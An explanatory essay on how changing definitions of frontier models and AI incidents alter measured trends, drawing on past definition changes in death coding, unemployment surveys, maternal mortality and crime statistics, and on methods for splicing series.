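# How definitions of frontier models and AI incidents change measured trends

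## What trackers count and how a definition enters a trend

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the computation used to train frontier AI models grew 5.3-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Under the definition of a frontier model that Epoch used in 2022, the same data give growth of 3.7-fold a year.

Neither figure is a mistake; they differ because the two definitions include different models, which grew at different rates. Any published AI trend is open to the same effect, because someone had to decide what to count. Most of the numbers in public discussion of AI's pace come from three kinds of series (repeated measurements of the same quantity over time): model trackers, which record how developers built each system; incident databases, which collect cases of harm; and capability indices, which combine test results into one score.

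### Who keeps the series and who uses them

Epoch AI keeps the largest public model tracker, with more than 3,500 models going back to 1950. The UK government and others cite its figures. Epoch labels a model "notable" if it meets a criterion such as many citations, a record test result or wide use. It labels a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when released, and "large-scale" if its training compute was above a fixed amount.

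Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) a computer performs to train a model. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines a floating-point operation as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Developers often do not publish the total, so Epoch AI estimates it. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer said that training took about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. That chip can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and Epoch assumed that it ran at 30% of this peak. Multiplying the days, the 86,400 seconds in a day, the peak speed and the 30% gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

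Numbers this large are easier to understand in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of November 2026, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 5-fold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The two rates at the start of this section are 0.72 and 0.57 orders of magnitude a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of about 36 over ten years.

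Epoch grades its estimates by confidence, and the lowest grade allows an error of about 30-fold in either direction. These errors distort a trend less than they distort a single entry, because the frontier language-model series has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The effects of a definition don't tend to cancel, because it determines which points are on the chart.

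The best-known incident database is the AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Its human editors read news stories and other public documents and open a record for each event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or near harm. The OECD runs the other large one, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process in which a news platform scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups stories about the same event, and the monitor searches these groups for AI incidents and hazards.

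Other publications reuse these counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses the AI Incident Database as its main source for incidents and reports 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* republishes the AI Index's series. Its chart of the world's AI incidents therefore depends on what a few database editors decide to record.

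A benchmark is a standard test of AI ability, such as a fixed set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI finds that a benchmark typically saturates within one to three years, meaning the best models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Capability indices exist because of this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's current count, on one scale. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them. The scale is arbitrary, set so that the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, instead publishes indices for single professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, these weight each ability by how often real tasks in that profession require it. Stanford HAI credits evaluators like these two with a major role in how people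 perceive model performance.

### Four ways for a count to grow

A good deal happens between an event and a tracker's total. A definition admits the event or shuts it out, somebody reports it or nobody does, and an editor or a program turns it into one record or several. Writing each step as a ratio gives an identity:

*Recorded count = events under a reference definition × scope factor × share reported × records per event*

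The reference definition is any wording that the analyst picks and holds constant, for example the one in force when the series began. The scope factor is the number of events that meet the current definition divided by the number that meet the reference definition, so a factor of 1.25 means that the current wording admits a quarter more. The share reported, also called coverage, is the fraction of events meeting the current definition that get into the data at all. Records per event is the number of entries divided by the number of distinct events behind them. (An entry that describes no qualifying event, because an editor made a mistake, ends up in this last term too.)

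The numerator of each ratio is the denominator of the next, so the intermediate terms cancel and the equation holds for any count. For the same reason, the equation explains nothing by itself. The four terms have to be measured separately, and a published series shows only their product.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The growth rate of the count is then the growth rate of events, plus the growth rate of the scope factor, plus that of the share reported, plus that of records per event. A rising line can come from any of the four. Here is an invented case in which the number of events does not change and the count doubles:

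| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events under the reference definition | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Scope factor | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| Share reported | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 0.29 |
| Records per event | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Recorded count | 120 | 240 | 2.00 | 0.69 |

None of the three changes would look alarming on its own. The editors took a somewhat broader view of harm, the press covered AI a little more closely, and one event in five got a second record. Together they doubled the count, and in the log column better coverage accounts for the largest part of the doubling, about 42%. The count can also stay flat while events increase, as it does if events rise by half and the share reported falls from 30% to 20%.

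Stanford HAI's count rose 55%, from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Even if no more events had happened in 2025 than in 2024, a rise of about 16% in each of the other three terms would have been enough to produce that increase. Reading the 55% as a rise in harm would therefore require fairly precise knowledge of those three terms, though this calculation is not evidence that events held steady.

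All three change in practice. According to the AI Incident Database, its scope depends on a "growing rule set" for accepting or rejecting reports, because nobody has clearly defined AI or the harms it may cause.

On the AI Incident Database's leaderboard of contributors, lead editor Daniel Atherton has 902 new incidents, anonymous submitters have 156 combined, and the next named person has 93. Because one person adds so many of the incidents, the share that gets reported, and therefore the annual total, probably depends partly on how much time he has. Model trackers also have gaps. Epoch AI has a training compute figure for 1,429 of 3,731 models (38%).

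The number of records an event gets depends on where editors draw its boundary. Under the AI Incident Database's current rules (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*), a coordinated campaign can have one record and a notable event within it another. A deepfake operation that hits several countries can therefore add one record or several to the count. Epoch avoids much of this ambiguity by preferring the version that used the most compute among closely related versions of a model.

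The identity describes counts, but two of the three kinds of series often report something else. For growth in training compute, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of the models' compute figures, and the definition determines which models are included in the fit. A capability index depends similarly on which benchmarks it includes and how much weight each one gets. In both cases, the question is still whether the number would have changed if only the rules had changed.

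### Jumps, slope changes and drift

A definition can distort a trend in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

In the simplest case, a tracker changes its rules on a certain date, the count jumps up or down once, and growth continues at its old pace. Only comparisons that span the date are distorted, and the error in annual growth shrinks as the span gets longer. A 25% wider scope adds 25% to growth in the year of the change, but about 4.6% a year to growth between the first and last points of a five-year series. If the change falls in the middle of the period, the error is about 50% larger for a line fitted through all the points. The OECD's monitor may contain such a jump, because the OECD documents a separate method for incidents before November 2024. Unless it reran the earlier months under the new method, a comparison across that date mixes two ways of collecting incidents.

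A changed slope is harder to correct than a jump. It arises when the events added by a new definition grow at a different rate from the ones already counted. Suppose a database records 100 cases of actual harm a year, rising 10% annually, and then starts to include near misses, which number 25 in the first year and rise 50% annually. The total goes from 125 to about 351 in five years, which is 23% a year. The scope factor is 1.25 at the start, as in the jump, but about 2.2 by the end. Measuring the difference only in the year of the change and scaling the old figures up by a quarter would remove the step but leave the steeper slope. Epoch's two rates for frontier compute differ in this way. The definitions behind them give different growth year after year, so no single correction at one date reconciles them.

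Drift is the slow kind of change, in which the written definition stays the same but people come to apply it differently. Atherton and McGregor describe their new version of the guide as keeping the old one's core distinctions while adding practices that editors had developed case by case. Good editors do this, but it can also shift the scope factor gradually, leaving analysts no date to mark. Counts can also shift without any editor's involvement. Epoch counts a paper's citations toward notability, and a paper from 2016 has had a decade to collect them, while one from 2025 has had about a year. On that criterion alone, counts for recent years will be lower now than after their papers have aged. Revisions work in the same direction, which is why Stanford HAI warns that incident totals for past years keep changing.

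Documentation does not always help to tell these apart. Epoch AI sets the citation bar for a notable model at 5,000 on one documentation page and at 1,000 on the page where users download the data. The field guide to the database defines frontier models as the top five by compute at release, while other Epoch pages use the top ten. In May 2025, Epoch logged that it had "clarified" the criterion for the frontier flag, but gave neither the old nor the new wording. The choice between five and ten makes little difference in this case, since Epoch found nearly the same growth rate for both. However, a reader who had only the label "frontier model" could not have known that without a recalculation.

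### Definitions made for another purpose

Most of these definitions were written for purposes other than measuring trends, and they may serve those purposes very well. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a group that includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models such thresholds will capture. A fixed threshold suits a law well because a company can work out before training starts whether the duties will apply. A relative threshold, such as the ten largest models, would be awkward because a company's legal duties could change when a rival released a larger model.

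A fixed compute threshold is a poor measure of how many companies are competing at the frontier. Epoch's large-scale category starts at 10^23 FLOP. Training runs had only recently become large enough to reach that level in 2020, when the largest model, GPT-3, used about three times the threshold. GPT-4, in 2023, used about 200 times the threshold by Epoch's estimate. Epoch now lists 521 models that exceeded the threshold or may have. The count will keep rising as long as training runs grow, even if the number of companies competing at the frontier stays the same.

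Incident records also have several uses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists preventing repeats of past harms, spotting new risks, checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance. Someone looking for new risks wants a broad definition that includes near misses, and would happily broaden it again next year. An insurer who wants a rate needs the definition to stay the same, and also needs to know how much AI is being used. Atherton and McGregor allow an extra record for an event within a campaign because it makes that event easier to find, which is sensible for an archive but makes the total harder to interpret. They acknowledge this, writing that the database is weakest "when treated as a complete statistical census".

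The Epoch Capabilities Index involves the same kind of trade-off. Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so each new model or test result improves the estimate for every other model. Epoch AI notes that a model's score may therefore shift slightly even when nobody has retested it. The updates help someone choosing between models today, but someone measuring progress has to take the scores for older and newer models from the same published version of the index, because a score saved in 2025 and one downloaded in 2026 come from different fits.

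## What happened when statistical agencies changed their definitions

Government statisticians have been changing their definitions for more than a century, and several times they have measured how a change affected their figures. Their records are probably the best evidence of how large an artefact can get, meaning a change in a series that comes from how it is measured rather than from what it measures. In the cases below, the artefact ranges from about 1% for US unemployment to a threefold difference for US maternal deaths. The agencies also got some of these measurements wrong at first, which is useful to know for anyone checking an AI trend in the same way.

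### Causes of death in 1999

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is the list of codes that health agencies use to record causes of death. A doctor writes the chain of conditions on the death certificate, and coders then pick the underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. In 1999 the United States switched from the ninth revision of the ICD to the tenth, which increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. Changes to the rules for picking the underlying cause affected the statistics more than the new categories did.

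Pneumonia is the clearest example. Under both revisions, coders replace the condition they first picked with another one on the certificate if the first is obviously a direct consequence of the other. The tenth revision treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than the ninth did. Identical certificates listing heart disease and pneumonia could therefore be counted as a pneumonia death in 1998 and a heart disease death in 1999.

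The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the federal agency that compiles US death records, measured how the switch from ICD–9 to ICD–10 affected cause-of-death counts by double coding, which means classifying the same deaths under both revisions. It took death certificates from 1996 that had already been coded under ICD–9 and coded them again under ICD–10. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño et al., 2001) reports the results for 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of that year's total. For each cause, the comparability ratio is the number of deaths under ICD–10 divided by the number under ICD–9. Both numbers describe the same deaths, so only the change in classification can make the ratio differ from 1.

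For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982. Applied to the national figures on either side of the switch, it gives this:

| Influenza and pneumonia | 1998 as published | 1998 × 0.6982 | 1999 | Raw change | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91,871 | 64,144 | 63,686 | −30.7% | −0.7% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 23.5 | −32.1% | −2.9% |

In the raw series, deaths from flu and pneumonia fell by almost a third in a single year. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the ratio, the simplest way to join the two series, removes nearly all of that fall. Without this adjustment, a reader would probably have looked for an explanation such as a vaccine or a mild winter.

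Alzheimer's disease moved the other way, with a ratio of 1.5536. The tenth revision attributed more than 10,000 additional deaths to it in 1996, about 95% of them from a neighbouring category called presenile dementia. Under the ninth revision, coders needed a definite diagnosis to record Alzheimer's disease, and they filed phrases such as "Alzheimer's dementia" under presenile dementia. Under the tenth, almost any mention of Alzheimer's was enough. Without adjustment, the series would have looked like an epidemic. For the same 1996 deaths, Alzheimer's was outside the country's top ten causes under the ninth revision and eighth under the tenth.

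The Alzheimer's ratio also has a problem that the pneumonia ratio doesn't. Anderson and colleagues point out that doctors were writing Alzheimer's-type dementia on certificates more and more often. Deaths under presenile dementia rose from 11,877 in 1996 to 15,672 in 1998, while deaths under Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Adding the two categories together for 1998 gives a ratio of about 1.69, and they thought the 1999 ratio could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. An analyst who scaled the 1998 Alzheimer's figure by the 1996 ratio would have got about 35,300 deaths, compared with about 38,400 in the two categories together. The "corrected" series would then have shown a rise of about 9% in 1999 even if there had been no more deaths than before. This is a real example of the changed-slope problem from the previous section.

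How officials interpret a single revision can also change the ratio. In the 2001 study, the ratio for motor vehicle deaths was 0.8527, an apparent 15% fall, because coders following the tenth revision (ICD-10) could no longer assume that a vehicle accident on a highway involved a *motor* vehicle. US officials later decided that the assumption was reasonable, which raised the ratio to 0.9754. Both calculations used ICD-10, so knowing which revision the country used was not enough to tell which ratio applied.

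Large numbers of deaths can also move between categories while the ratio stays near 1, because the ratio measures only the net effect. Cancer's ratio was 1.0068, yet a substantial number of deaths moved into the category, mostly from pneumonia, while others moved out to HIV and to tumours of uncertain behaviour. The new revision lowered the heart disease count by only about 1.4%, but that was 8,841 deaths. Suicide and homicide counts barely changed, so those series can be compared across 1999 without adjustment.

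The 2001 ratios were preliminary because coders had not yet processed many of the records that the software rejected. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File* describes the finished file, which has 2,318,212 records, only 0.9% of which lack the new codes. *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from CDC, the parent agency of NCHS, gives final ratios of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia and 1.5812 for Alzheimer's disease, which are close to the early estimates. The page also warns against applying a national ratio to a single age, race or sex group, because the mix of causes differs between groups.

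Putting the tenth revision into use took a team of epidemiologists, statisticians and programmers over seven years. The agency made the change, and accepted the resulting break in series, because it believed a classification has to keep up with medicine and match what other countries use.

### Unemployment in 1994

Double coding works when the old records contain everything the new definition needs. Survey records often don't, because the new definition requires new questions that earlier respondents were never asked. Agencies then usually do a parallel run, conducting the old and new surveys side by side for a while and comparing the results.

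In January 1994, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau launched a new version of the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of 60,000 households used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They rewrote the questions and moved the interviews to laptops. The old questionnaire dated from 1967. Interviewers who thought a respondent looked like a homemaker opened with "What were you doing most of last week—keeping house or something else?", and many respondents had come to use "layoff" for a permanent job loss, while the survey meant a temporary one.

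The US Census Bureau and Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced a redesigned Current Population Survey in January 1994. For the 18 months before that, they tested the new version on a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month. The test indicated that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by 0.5 percentage points, with a larger increase for women than for men.

The bureau then swapped the questionnaires between the two samples. From January to May 1994, the main survey used the new questionnaire and the parallel survey used the old one. If the new questions raised measured unemployment, the parallel survey should now have shown a lower rate than the main one, but its rate was still higher. In *The CPS after the Redesign*, Polivka and Miller (1998) concluded that something about the parallel survey other than its questionnaire was raising measured unemployment.

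Leaving out sampling error, the logic fits in two lines, where the gap is the parallel survey's unemployment rate minus the main survey's:

*Gap before January 1994 = parallel survey effect + new method effect*

*Gap after January 1994 = parallel survey effect − new method effect*

Half the sum of the two gaps is the parallel survey effect, and half the difference is the effect of the new method. Before the swap, the bureau had only the first gap, which combined both effects, so it had implicitly assumed that the parallel survey effect was zero. Polivka and Miller fitted a fuller version to 20 months of data, with a separate term for each month's true unemployment rate. They estimated the parallel survey effect at 0.41 points and the new method effect at 0.079 points. The method effect had a standard error of 0.076, so it was not distinguishable from zero. The two estimates add up to 0.49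 points, almost exactly the 0.5 that the first comparison had attributed to the questionnaire alone.

Supervisors said in focus groups that interviewers on the parallel survey had smaller caseloads, so they had more time to follow up with households that didn't respond at first, and the supervisors had more time to oversee the work. The two samples also had different designs, and people may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Polivka and Miller couldn't separate these explanations, but their analysis didn't require them to.

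Their answer assumes that each questionnaire worked the same way before and after the swap. That might not be true of the old questions, because many of the parallel households had got used to the new ones before switching. In January 88% of them had, and by May 50% had. If that experience had affected their answers, the gap between the surveys should have changed as these households rotated out, but on average it didn't shrink. Other researchers used payroll data and unemployment insurance claims to estimate what the old survey would have found in 1994, and also got an effect of about 0.08 points. That agreement is the strongest reason to believe the later figure.

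An economist using the first estimate would have added half a point to the 1993 average unemployment rate of 6.8%. Unemployment would then have appeared to fall by about 0.4 points in 1994 even without any change in the labour market. The bureau did not revise its published figures.

The small overall effect is also a poor guide to the parts. Among the measures that Polivka and Miller checked:

| Measure | New method ÷ old method |
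|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone 16 and over | 1.009 (not significant) |
| Unemployment rate, men 65 and over | 1.69 |
| Share of unemployed who were new to the job market | 0.622 |
| Share of unemployed who were re-entering it | 1.308 |
| Share of unemployed out of work 15 weeks or more | 1.169 |
| Share of workers in part-time jobs for economic reasons | 0.806 |
| Women's employment as a share of population | 1.016 |

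Several of these come from small changes in wording. The old survey counted people as having worked before only if they had held a full-time job for at least two weeks. The new one accepted any job, which turned many "new entrants" into "re-entrants". The last ratio, though small, is equivalent to about 750,000 more women in work. Polivka and Miller note that as the population ages, the redesign's effect on older people could start to change the overall unemployment rate, even if it had not done so in 1994.

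### Maternal deaths and the pregnancy checkbox

The other two cases involve changes in how records were filled in. Death certificates often failed to mention a recent pregnancy, so the 2003 version of the US standard certificate added a checkbox for it. States adopted the new form at different times, from 2003 to 2017, and for much of that period the national maternal mortality rate combined data from states with and without the checkbox. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) stopped publishing an official rate after 2007.

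It started again in January 2020. Hoyert and Miniño (2020), in *Maternal mortality in the United States*, give 658 maternal deaths for 2018, or 17.4 per 100,000 live births. Without the information from the checkbox, the rate would have been about 8.7, half as much. For earlier years the difference was larger. HealthDay's *CDC releases first data on maternal mortality since 2007* (2020), a news summary of the agency's three reports, gives rates of 20.9 in 2015 and 21.8 in 2016 with the checkbox, against 8.7 in both years without it. In death counts, HealthDay (2020) reports 1,527 maternal deaths in 2015 and 2016 with the box and 498 without, a comparability ratio of 3.07. (The rates imply a smaller one, about 2.4 to 2.5.)

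Part of the difference is due to doctors and other certifiers mistakenly ticking the box for women who had not been pregnant. NCHS found that this happened most among older women. Even a low error rate inflates the count a lot, because maternal deaths are rare compared with other deaths of women. If 60,000 women of childbearing age die in a year of causes unrelated to pregnancy, and certifiers wrongly tick the box for 0.5% of them, the count rises by 300, nearly half of the official total for 2018.

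So the National Center for Health Statistics changed the rule again, starting with the 2018 data. According to its *Implementation of New Coding Methods*, coders had previously ignored a ticked pregnancy box with no other mention of a maternal condition only if the woman was 55 or over, and they now ignored it from age 45. The new rule created another break in the trend. The maternal mortality rate was 21.8 per 100,000 live births in 2016 and 17.4 in 2018, a 20% fall that a reader could easily mistake for an improvement in maternal health.

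The agency's statisticians used the staggered adoption of the pregnancy checkbox to estimate how much of the long rise in maternal mortality was real. In *The Impact of the Pregnancy Checkbox and Misclassification on Maternal Mortality Trends* (2020), Rossen, Womack and colleagues compared rates before and after each state adopted the checkbox. They then predicted national rates for 1999 to 2017 under two scenarios, one in which every state had the checkbox throughout and one in which no state ever did. HealthDay reports that the checkbox raised the rate by an average of 9.6 deaths per 100,000 births. To check for errors, the researchers also tabulated by state how often certifiers had ticked a pregnancy box for girls under 10 and women 55 and over, for whom the correct number is close to zero.

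A later study in *JAMA Pediatrics* by Robin Park of the University of Oxford and colleagues used a related method, staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in states that have just adopted the checkbox with the change over the same period in states that have not. According to HealthDay's *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates tied to increase in reported rates*, they attributed 6.78 deaths per 100,000 births to the checkbox, or 66% of the increase from 2000 to 2019. The estimate may be lower than 9.6 partly because they studied only mothers aged 15 to 44, excluding the ages with the most errors. Park told reporters that the adjusted rate "has been relatively constant since 2000", according to ACDIS's *Pregnancy checkbox on death certificates changed rate of maternal deaths, data shows*. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with the 66% figure, which leaves about a third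 of the rise, roughly 3.5 deaths per 100,000, unexplained by the checkbox.

In 2024 another group, which included Justin Brandt of NYU, avoided modelling by ignoring the checkbox and counting only deaths whose listed causes mentioned pregnancy. An article in IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper, compares their figures with the official ones. Between 1999–2002 and 2018–2021, the official rate rose from 9.65 to 23.6 per 100,000, while the recounted rate went from 10.2 to 10.4. HealthDay's *Maternal Deaths Overestimated With Reliance on Pregnancy Checkbox* adds that in the recount, deaths from direct obstetric causes, such as complications of birth, fell from 7.05 to 5.82. Since the total was nearly flat, deaths from conditions that pregnancy made worse must have risen, from about 3.2 to 4.6. In the official data for 2018–2021, 87% of the deaths in this second category were counted only because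 of the checkbox.

Our World in Data's *The rise in reported maternal mortality rates in the US* (2024) describes the increase between 2003 and 2017 as largely a change in measurement, and the evidence for that is strong. The true level of maternal mortality is harder to settle. Creanga, Thoma and MacDorman (2020), in *Value and disvalue of the pregnancy checkbox on death certificates*, argue that the checkbox produces errors in both directions and that the accuracy of the 2018 method was unknown because nobody had validated it. Defenders of the checkbox have a good case, since it was added because the old certificates missed maternal deaths. The flat series without it is therefore probably consistent over time but too low in every year. The checkbox is useful to a public health department trying to find every maternal death, but a trend starting in 1999 is better measured without it.

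The maternal mortality rate also kept rising after every state had adopted the pregnancy checkbox and while the coding rule stayed fixed. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Q & A on 2020 Maternal Mortality Data* gives rates of 17.4 deaths per 100,000 live births in 2018, 20.1 in 2019 and 23.8 in 2020. State adoption cannot explain that increase. The pandemic may explain some of the 2020 rise but not the 2019 one, and certifiers may have been ticking the box more often.

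### Recorded crime

England and Wales measure crime through police records and the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of households about crimes they experienced in the past year, whether or not they told the police. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from the police figures because of doubts about how crimes were recorded. Later that year the police inspectorate estimated from an audit that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes the public reported to them, and 33% of the violent ones.

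Police forces tightened up their recording. In the year to March 2015, police-recorded violence against the person rose by 23%, while the household survey found no significant change in violence. The Office for National Statistics, which publishes both, attributed most of the rise in the police figures to better recording. That is plausible, because if police had been recording 67% of reported violence, an increase to about 82% would be enough to produce a 23% rise on its own. The definition of assault had not changed, but police were recording a larger share of the violence reported to them, which changes the "share reported" term in the previous section's identity.

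In the United States, the FBI for decades counted rape as "carnal knowledge of a female forcibly and against her will", which left out male victims and many kinds of assault. From 2013 its definition covered penetration of any victim without consent, whether or not force was used. The FBI published national estimates under both definitions for several years. For 2014 they were about 84,000 under the old definition and 117,000 under the new one, a ratio of about 1.39. Both figures are estimates because local police forces did not all switch at once. The count under the old definition also kept rising over the next few years, which the new wording cannot explain. More victims may have come forward, or more rapes may have occurred. Publishing both series makes this separate rise visible but does not show its cause.

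### What each design can measure

Double coding applies both definitions to the same events, reporting and number of records, so the comparability ratio measures only the scope factor. An incident database that keeps the articles behind its records could double code a past year, which would take some editors' time. However, the ratio applies only to the year coded, and the Alzheimer's figures show that it can be out of date within two years. Coding two separate years would show whether the ratio is changing.

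It also assumes that the people who fill in the records would have written the same things under either definition. That may not be true for maternal deaths. A doctor who has ticked the pregnancy checkbox on a modern certificate may not mention pregnancy again in the causes of death, so ignoring the checkbox to recreate the old rule could make the count too low. Park mentions anecdotal evidence of the opposite, that the box makes coders more likely to add a pregnancy-related cause. *Improving US maternal mortality reporting by analyzing literal text on death certificates* (MacDorman, Thoma and Declercq, 2020) used the words that certifiers wrote in 2016 and 2017, which is closer to the source but still depends on what they chose to write.

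Staggered adoption is the best substitute when the change affects how people collect the information. While only some states have adopted the pregnancy checkbox, the others indicate what would have happened without it. The estimate is good only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. If a state redesigned its certificate and trained its doctors in the same year, the effect of both would be attributed to the checkbox. The method also can't be used after 2017, because no state was left to compare with. One partial check is to look at records where the new rule should matter less. Rossen, Ahrens and colleagues did this in *Rural-urban differences in maternal mortality trends in the US, 1999-2017*. When they restricted the analysis to direct and specific causes of maternal death, which are probably less prone to error, the trends became much weaker.

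A parallel run can capture the combined effect of changes to questions, staff and equipment. That is useful, but it caused a problem in 1994, when the bureau learned only through the swap that it was partly comparing two teams of interviewers. An AI tracker would face the same problem if new coders tested new rules while the old coders kept using the old ones. Unless the two teams traded places at some point, the tracker could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the coders.

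An independent survey can detect drift in how police record crime, which double coding cannot do because there is no separate old and new definition to compare. The Crime Survey never used police files, so changes in police recording could not affect it, and the gap between the two series was the evidence that recording had changed. The gap gives only a rough measure of that change, because the survey has sampling error and its own definition of violence. The survey also misses homicide, because it interviews victims, and it picks up too few of the rarest serious attacks to track them from year to year. Police and hospital records are still the better source for those crimes, even though changes in recording can affect them.

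## Joining an old series to a new one

A tracker that changes its definition ends up with one series that stops and another that starts. To measure growth across the change, somebody has to join them, and the common methods can give quite different answers from the same data. Here is an invented incident database that widened its definition at the start of 2025 and then recounted 2024 under the new rules:

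| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old definition | 100 | 130 | – |
| New definition | – | 195 | 234 |

Someone who recorded only the figure published each year would have 100, 130 and 234, and would conclude that incidents rose by 80% in 2025. Economists call joining two series end to end, with no overlap, butt-splicing. It happens in official data too. In cecedi's *Break in data*, a thread on an econometrics forum, a researcher asks what to do about IMF series with a note marking where two versions were butt-spliced.

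### Scaling by the overlap

The 2024 recount makes a better join possible, because it gives a comparability ratio for that year, 195 ÷ 130 = 1.5. Multiplying the old figures by it, as with the 1998 pneumonia deaths, joins the two series:

*Joined value for an earlier year = old count for that year × comparability ratio in the shared year*

Multiplying the 2023 figure by 1.5 to match the wider definition gives 150, so the joined series is 150 in 2023, 195 in 2024 and 234 in 2025. Incidents rose by 20% in 2025, and the rest of the apparent 80% rise came from the wider definition (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8).

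The same series shows a 30% rise from 2023 to 2024, but this is just the growth in the old series, because multiplying every old figure by the same number doesn't change the percentage growth between them. Anyone who uses this method assumes that the old definition missed the same proportion of cases in every earlier year. The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Backcasting* (2018), a draft guide for national statistical offices, calls this "a strong assumption".

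Suppose the database's editors go back to 2023 and find that 130 cases meet the new definition, so the ratio that year was 1.3. Growth from 2023 to 2024 was then 50%, where the splice gave 30%. The 20% for 2025 stays correct, since both of its figures were counted under the new rules. In general:

*True growth factor = growth factor of the old series × (ratio in the later year ÷ ratio in the earlier year)*

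A ratio can move like this even if nobody changes how they apply either definition. Say the database contains only vehicle accidents and deepfakes, and the new rules count 10% more accidents and 90% more deepfakes than the old ones. In 2023 the old count was 75 accidents and 25 deepfakes, so the overall ratio was 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1.9 = 1.3. In 2024 the old count was 65 of each, and the ratio rose to 1.5 because deepfakes, which the old rules undercounted more, made up a larger share of cases. I expect this to happen often in AI incident data, since new kinds of misuse can go from rare to common within a year or two.

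Scaling each category separately fixes the problem in this case. The 75 accidents become 82.5 and the 25 deepfakes become 47.5, for a correct total of 130. For the same reason, the UN Statistics Division recommends mechanical splicing for detailed series rather than for totals. The parts then won't add up to a total spliced separately (150 here). The IMF's *Quarterly National Accounts Manual* calls this gap a "chain discrepancy" and tells compilers to leave it alone, because removing it would distort at least one of the series. Scaling by category also can't help with a kind of case that the old definition excluded completely, since any ratio times zero is zero.

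Another problem with large databases is that coders may only have time to classify a sample under both definitions. Suppose the count was 13,000 under the old definition in 2024 and 23,400 under the new one in 2025, and coders checked a random 200 of the 2025 records against the old definition. If 133 of them met it, and the new definition includes everything in the old one, the ratio of the new count to the old for 2025 is about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.37 to 1.66. Growth in 2025 could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 32%.

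### Using two overlaps

If coders classify a second, earlier year under both definitions, the ratio no longer has to be constant. The simplest approach is to assume that it changed by the same percentage each year between the two overlaps. For years *a* and *b* with known ratios, the ratio in a year *t* between them is:

*r(t) = r(a)^(1 − w) × r(b)^w, where w = (t − a) ÷ (b − a)*

If the ratio in the invented database was 1.2 in 2020 and 1.5 in 2024, then *w* for 2023 is 0.75, the estimated ratio is 1.42, and growth from 2023 to 2024 is 37%.

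When two series overlap in only one year, economists often interpolate by assuming that the old series was exactly right in some earlier base year, so that the ratio between the two was 1. de la Fuente (2009), in *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series*, shows that this can badly distort growth rates. When Spain's statistical institute introduced new national accounts, the number of jobs in 2000 went up by 7.55%, mostly because a redesigned survey found more part-time workers. The institute kept its original figure for 1995 and spread the whole revision over the five years in between, although part-time workers had presumably been undercounted before 1995 as well. This added about 1.5 percentage points a year to job growth and turned a modest rise in labour productivity into a fall.

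Constant scaling gave odd results for Spain too. The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura, whom de la Fuente cites, calculated that carrying the latest ratio all the way back raises the estimate of Spain's 1954 GDP by more than 30%. That would make the country's relative income in the 1950s implausibly high.

De la Fuente's own method falls between the two. It starts from the idea that the activities an old series misses are often new ones that grow faster than the rest, so the gap widens slowly at first and then quickly:

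*log r(t) = log r(T) × ρ^((T − t) ÷ T)*

Here *T* is the number of years from the start of the old series to the join, and ρ is the share of the final gap (in logs) that already existed at the start. A ρ of 1 gives constant scaling. For Spanish jobs he chose 0.9, and admitted that he had no hard data for it. In the invented database, the 2020 overlap supplies the value, log 1.2 ÷ log 1.5 = 0.45. The methods compare like this:

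| How the 2023 ratio was obtained | Ratio | 2023 count | Growth, 2023 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from 2024 | 1.50 | 150 | 30% |
| Interpolated between 2020 and 2024 | 1.42 | 142 | 37% |
| De la Fuente's method | 1.39 | 139 | 40% |
| Recount of 2023 | 1.30 | 130 | 50% |

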